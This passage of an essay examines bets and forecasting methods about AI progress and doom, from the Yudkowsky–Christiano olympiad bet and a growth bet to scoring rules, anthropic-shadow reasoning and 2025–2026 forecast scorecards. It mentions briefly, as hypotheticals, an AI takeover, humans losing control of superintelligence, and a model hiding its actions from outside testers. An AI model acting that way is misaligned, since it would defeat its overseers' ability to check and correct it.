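In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. For the pessimist it hardly differs, so one who wants money now should take the cheapest loan available. One of Grilo's readers thought Colbourn could borrow 10,000 and repay about 15,000 after four years, which would leave him better off than the bet if the world survived and no worse off if it didn't.

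Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. Even 15% is cheaper than the bet, so the risk of losing the collateral matters more than the interest rate.

Collateral is also a problem for the bet. If the pessimist has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Readers told Colbourn that he would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money. At a 5% return, that gift would leave him about €12,000 poorer in 2028 if everyone survived, while the bet would leave him €20,000 poorer. He replied that he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about an even chance of a long term. Locking some of it up would therefore be less of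 a burden, but the bet would still cost him more than the gift.

His better answer was that he expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, so giving away €10,000 of them would cost him more than the bet. But if money doubles over the period, (1 + *r*)ᵀ is 2 and the break-even threshold is zero, so he would gain from the bet however unlikely doom was. His acceptance would then be evidence that he was confident in his investments, but only weak evidence that he feared AI.

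The optimist also has to worry that the pessimist won't pay. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep money for afterwards, and one reader argued that a person sure of doom should spend everything on preventing it and deal with the damage to their reputation if they survive. Colbourn said he was only perhaps 60% sure of doom and valued his reputation above the sums at stake. He also thought that taking what you can now at everyone else's expense was the attitude that had made AI dangerous. He had considered offering his house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract.

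Jones thought this lack of trust was the real barrier. He guessed that a lender would want $2 back after 12 years for each dollar lent with collateral, and maybe $4 without it. At a 5% annual return, the loan with collateral suits a pessimist who gives doom more than a 10% chance, while the loan without it suits only someone above 55%. Honest pessimists therefore get worse terms because other people doubt them, and many who are seriously worried will sensibly refuse the deal.

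Colbourn said that a major motive was to show how serious he was. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI to go faster and thought the danger was nonsense, and he regretted that most of the people who took his bets already shared some of his concern. A reader objected that bets are less useful as evidence of what anyone believes when people accept bad odds for the publicity. The formula supports this objection, because if the publicity was worth another €5,000 to Colbourn, his break-even chance of doom falls from 40% to 10%.

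Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky proposed, half as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030, so if he has to pay, that will be weak evidence about his judgement.

### Why aren't pessimists deep in debt?

Caplan added in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last few years. He said pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

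People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that widespread fear of unaligned AI would push up real interest rates. They took low rates to mean that investors rejected AI timelines of under ten years, and pointed out that anyone who disagrees can borrow cheaply. But low rates are evidence about what investors in general expect, and a small group of people could sincerely fear AI without affecting rates.

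How much a pessimist should borrow depends on the yearly risk of doom. A 2% yearly risk makes saving less attractive by about as much as a two-point fall in interest rates, and few people would respond to that by borrowing all they could. A pessimist who believes only that superintelligence would kill everyone, with no view about when anyone will build it, has even less reason to borrow that much. Extra money is also of little use to someone who already has enough to last until the end.

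Caplan's remark applies more strongly to people who think doom is more likely than not within a few years. Colbourn came fairly close to meeting it. He offered to take bets of up to $250,000 and sell a rental house if he lost. But he wanted the money to help prevent the catastrophe, which seems a more natural use than a long holiday for someone who thinks prevention might work.

### The olympiad gold

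Bets on intermediate steps in AI progress avoid most of these problems because they can settle while both bettors are alive, as Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on seven milestones did.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI's abilities would grow smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a chance of under 8% that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave a chance of over 16%.

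Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI succeeded, the odds on Yudkowsky's judgement relative to Christiano's would double, because he had given success a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. If none did, the odds on Christiano's judgement would rise by about a tenth, because he had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano later conceded that neither had thought about the question very carefully, and that observers could reasonably change their minds by less.

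Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both performed at gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. The olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which hadn't entered, published its own. Only a tenth of the human contestants won gold, according to Davies (2025).

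Still, both men had thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky's 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both far worse than an answer of 50% would have got. A reader set up a prediction market on the question. Its users at one point put the chance at 58%, and one of them bet it down to 40% because the odds seemed very favorable. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were further off than either man.

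Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He listed no change to his probability of doom, but a harder takeoff would presumably leave less time to correct mistakes. If the chance of doom were 40% after a hard takeoff and 15% after a gradual one (both numbers are invented), raising the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% would raise the chance of doom from 22.5% to 27.5%. This increase depends on the assumption that doom is more likely after a hard takeoff, which the medal does not test.

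Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a better bet. Yudkowsky had named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so the payout would have to come just before the end. A pessimist who expects catastrophe without an economic boom first has the same problem with growth bets as with survival bets.

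### Explosive growth by 2033

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, made a larger bet on economic growth. Under the published terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak must be at least a year old, and a rebound from a deep recession won't count because growth is measured from the peak. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

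MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. All the sums rise with inflation, and none of the money is in escrow. The bet settles as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, or in early 2034 if none has. If MacAskill wins, Moll must give the money to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

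The bet's four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the blogger who wrote that "a bet is a tax on bullshit" said neither side was bullshitting, and sided with Moll.

The terms don't mention catastrophe, so the 20% isn't quite a forecast of explosive growth. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 30% chance, but thinks half of those cases would end in disaster before anyone paid. On MacAskill's terms, that person has a 15% chance of winning $40,000 and a 70% chance of losing $10,000, for an expected loss of $1,000. They should refuse the bet even though they put the chance of growth well above 20%. In a market full of such people, the odds would look reassuring because they would understate how likely the bettors thought growth was.

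If MacAskill wins, people who felt safe because they expected AI to change the economy slowly will no longer have that reason. But his win won't show whether the change will end well. Barnett, who thinks extinction unlikely, has also bet on explosive growth. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes his wager with Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if world output or energy use jumps 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. If Moll wins, that will be some evidence that transformative AI is further off, though limits in robotics, regulation or slow adoption could also hold back growth while AI inside a few companies became dangerous.

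Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, bet on a drastic change in world output in either direction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay him $5,000 if, in some year up to 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Unlike the Moll–MacAskill bet, this one covers a disaster that people survive, but Karnofsky would receive the same payment for a golden age.

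Yudkowsky made a bet in 2008 that is more directly about the danger. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post recalled paying him $10, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world isn't destroyed. The bet has no deadline, so Yudkowsky doesn't lose it if years pass without superintelligence. Leaving interest aside, he gains on average if the chance of ever having to pay is below 1%. Someone who expects superintelligence to go well because its builders will align it has no reason to bet against him, since he would owe nothing in that case.

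## Scoring a long forecast before it resolves

A bet usually depends on a single date, but you can score a timeline forecast at several checkpoints chosen in advance. At each one, you check whether the event has happened yet and use the Brier score (lower is better) to compare the forecast's probability with the outcome.

Suppose forecaster A gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 30% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030. Forecaster B gives it 1%, 3% and 8%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, A's squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. B's squared errors average 0.0025.

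| What happens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone by the end of 2030 | 0.117 | 0.0025 |
| Milestone in 2029 | 0.117 | 0.282 |
| Milestone in 2026 | 0.250 | 0.596 |

A's forecast of 50% gets the same score whether the milestone arrives in 2029 or not at all, because 50% is equally far from yes and no. B's forecast scores almost perfectly in one case and worse than A's in the other.

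If the milestone doesn't arrive, B's score is almost 50 times better than A's, but this greatly exaggerates how much more people should trust B. A gave a 50% chance to nothing happening by 2030 and B gave it 92%, so the odds on A relative to B should fall by a little less than half. A's score is also better than 0.183, the average A should expect if A's probabilities were exactly right.

### Three checkpoints, one event

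The three answers depend on each other. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2030, it hadn't arrived by 2027 or 2025 either. Only four of the eight combinations of yes and no are possible.

Adding checkpoints therefore changes the score without adding evidence. If A had also given 2% by 2023 and 5% by 2024, including those two dates would improve A's score from 0.117 to 0.071 once 2030 had passed without the event. Anyone who chooses the checkpoints afterwards can make a forecaster look better or worse.

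One way around this is to use the hazard, the chance that the milestone arrives in a period if it hasn't arrived before. A's hazards for the three periods are 10%, 22% and 29%, so A gives a probability of 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.71, or 50%, that the milestone won't arrive in any of them. The product is the same however finely you divide the years, so forecasters gain nothing from extra checkpoints under a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

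No scoring rule can test calibration with one event, though. A gave one 50% forecast, and its outcome can't show whether the things A calls 50% likely happen half the time. Even 20 unrelated forecasts of 50% are a weak test, because a calibrated forecaster has about a 96% chance of seeing anywhere from 6 to 14 of the events happen. Asking a hundred people about the same milestone doesn't help much either, because all their scores depend on the same outcome.

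### When only survivors keep score

Forecasts of extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to score them if they came true. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is *p* and publishes *q*. The expected Brier score is normally *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But nobody would survive to apply the first term, the penalty if extinction happens, so the forecaster does best by publishing zero, whatever they believe. People might survive a permanent loss of control, so forecasts of that could still be scored.

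Researchers also disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk at all. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could destroy all observers, because nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past. They called this hidden part of the possible record the "anthropic shadow".

In the main example from Ćirković and colleagues, each period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Humanity is much more likely to survive a history with few eruptions, so survivors should typically find eruptions in only one period out of eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate they find. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the researchers concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability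 estimates".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas points out that survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the effect.

Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods with one eruption, and the eruption rate is either one period in two or one in eleven. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among histories with survivors, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio you would get by treating the eruptions as tosses of a biased coin and ignoring survival.

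Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She studies the same geological record as Jack, an Earthling. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but they have both learned the same things about Earth's volcanoes, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate.

This argument assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on how eruptions affect the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks this is right, but he expects disagreement, because on some views, learning which person you are should shift your beliefs towards histories with fewer people.

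If Thomas is right, a year without an AI catastrophe is ordinary evidence against a pessimist's forecast, even though nobody could have observed the catastrophe. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that the yearly risk from them is tiny. But most of those years aren't evidence about AI risk, because pessimists and optimists agree that no AI could have killed anyone then.

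### How much a probability should move

We can also check a forecaster's probabilities without knowing the outcome. The martingale rule limits how they should drift, and a related rule limits how much they should fluctuate.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. For probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ of the same event, they define

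movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty removed = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, a rational forecaster's movement must equal the uncertainty removed. For a single revision, movement minus uncertainty removed equals (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁), which averages zero by the martingale rule.

Forecaster A, for example, initially gives a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25. At each checkpoint, A learns only whether the milestone has arrived.

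| When it arrives | A's chance of this | A's successive probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | 10% | 50%, 100% | 0.25 |
| 2026–2027 | 20% | 50%, 44%, 100% | 0.31 |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 50%, 44%, 29%, 100% | 0.54 |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 50% | 50%, 44%, 29%, 0% | 0.11 |

The average movement, weighted by A's own probabilities, is 0.25, as the rule requires. But if the event were extinction, survivors would see only the last row, where A moves less than half as much as the average, and they might think A had been too stubborn. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single stream of probabilities cannot prove that a forecaster moved too little, because a rational forecaster can sometimes reach certainty through many tiny steps.

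A single stream of forecasts can show that a forecaster moved too much, but only if the movement is large. If movement is measured as the sum of squared changes, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, and Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is about 1.31. Someone who switched between 40% and 60% every three months would need more than eight years to pass even the lower figure. Larger swings are easier to detect. Denain and Steinhardt give a bound showing that a well-calibrated forecast has less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten times.

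The test works better across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. They could be overreacting to news or giving too little weight to what they already knew.

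This test would be useful for AI forecasters, but most of them don't publish the numbers it needs. It requires repeated probabilities for one event by one fixed date, whereas the long records of Kokotajlo and Lifland consist mostly of median dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no similar limit on how much a stream of expected values should move unless you also know the forecaster's spread, and median dates presumably have the same problem. If forecasters also published their probability of TED-AI by the end of 2030 at every update, outsiders could start applying the test.

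### What short-range scorecards found

Questions that resolve within a year or two provide more outcomes to score. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

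| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
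| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but they expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error, since revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and many people had assumed it would double or triple.

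They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings, with medians of 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to judge anyone by.

Cotra came third out of the 421. In her own review, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had expected about $17 billion in revenue. Her third-place finish despite those errors suggests that the questions were hard.

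In January 2026 she listed ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would manage each by the end of the year, giving five about 80% and the other five about 20%. She graded the forecasts early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
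| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not done, but possible by December |
| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent long text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

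AI had proved new theorems but perhaps couldn't write them up well enough, so it was unclear whether it could produce the mathematics paper. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her percentages could still turn out well calibrated, since she expected four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones.

Ten questions are too few to measure calibration well, however. If her 80% estimate is accurate, there is a 74% chance that at least four of the five easier tasks will succeed. If the true success rate for such tasks is only 60%, there is still a 34% chance.

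Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, instead asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as how many mathematical theorems AI would solve (Carlini, 2025). It was too early to grade the answers, but a set of intervals can show overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose 30 people out of 100 give intervals entirely below 50 theorems and another 30 give intervals entirely above it. Whatever happens, at least 30 people will be wrong, three times as many as there should be if their 90% intervals were calibrated. This method can only show that a group's intervals are too narrow, and it can't identify which people gave the narrow ones.

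Todd's October 2026 comparison covers 18 months, the longest period of the four, and includes more kinds of forecaster than the others. He combined forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he had joined in August 2025, with company leaders' statements and his own earlier writing. He was marking his own forecasts too, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he marked himself down. He had expected AI to reach 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and it had reached 53% a year early. He had given a 7% chance of AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

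Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd found that things company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Epoch AI found that benchmark forecasts were about right, Cotra thought her 2025 benchmark forecasts were too high, and Todd thought almost everyone's forecasts were too low. The answers depended heavily on who was asked. AI Digest's readers expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and were almost exactly right. Months later, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the expert panel's forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

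The period also mattered, because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could be sure in early 2025 that the faster trend would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. Forecasts for 2026 had to allow for another year of the faster trend, so any error in the assumed speed would grow over a longer period. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

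A forecast's score also depends on which questions are chosen. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but they correctly predicted that it would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. AI Digest's readers overestimated how much it would worry the public.

### From test scores to views on doom

Suppose two people assign the same probabilities to every possible benchmark score and revenue figure for the next five years, but one thinks superintelligence has a 70% chance of ending in doom and the other thinks 5%. No benchmark score or revenue figure from those years should change anyone's relative trust in them, because both gave it the same probability.

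Accuracy on benchmarks matters where someone's view on doom depends on the speed of progress. Being right about FrontierMath may also be weak evidence of careful thinking in general, but judging by the scorecards, it shouldn't count for much. Among AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

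In the same tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI. The rule also can't be used to forecast an AI takeover, because there are no past takeovers to extrapolate from.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly argues that the forecasters with the best records did well by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits this pattern, since its misses, such as the internet splitting into ideological blocs, were mostly political and cultural. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to have a growing influence on how AI turns out, and forecasters can't use a graph to predict whether the United States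 and China will negotiate.

Nardo also credits these forecasters with predicting misalignment by reasoning about concepts. Correct predictions of misalignment would be much better evidence about doom, but readers can't check this claim from the successes Nardo lists, which are mostly about capabilities.

A forecast of doom is also usually conditional, such as the chance that humans will lose control of superintelligence if someone builds it. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to conditional ones, so *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts them first among the remaining challenges. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so forecasters could start with conditions that companies meet every few months. For example, before a developer releases its next model,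 forecasters could publish the chance that outside testers will catch the model hiding its actions, and state how the result would change their estimate of doom.
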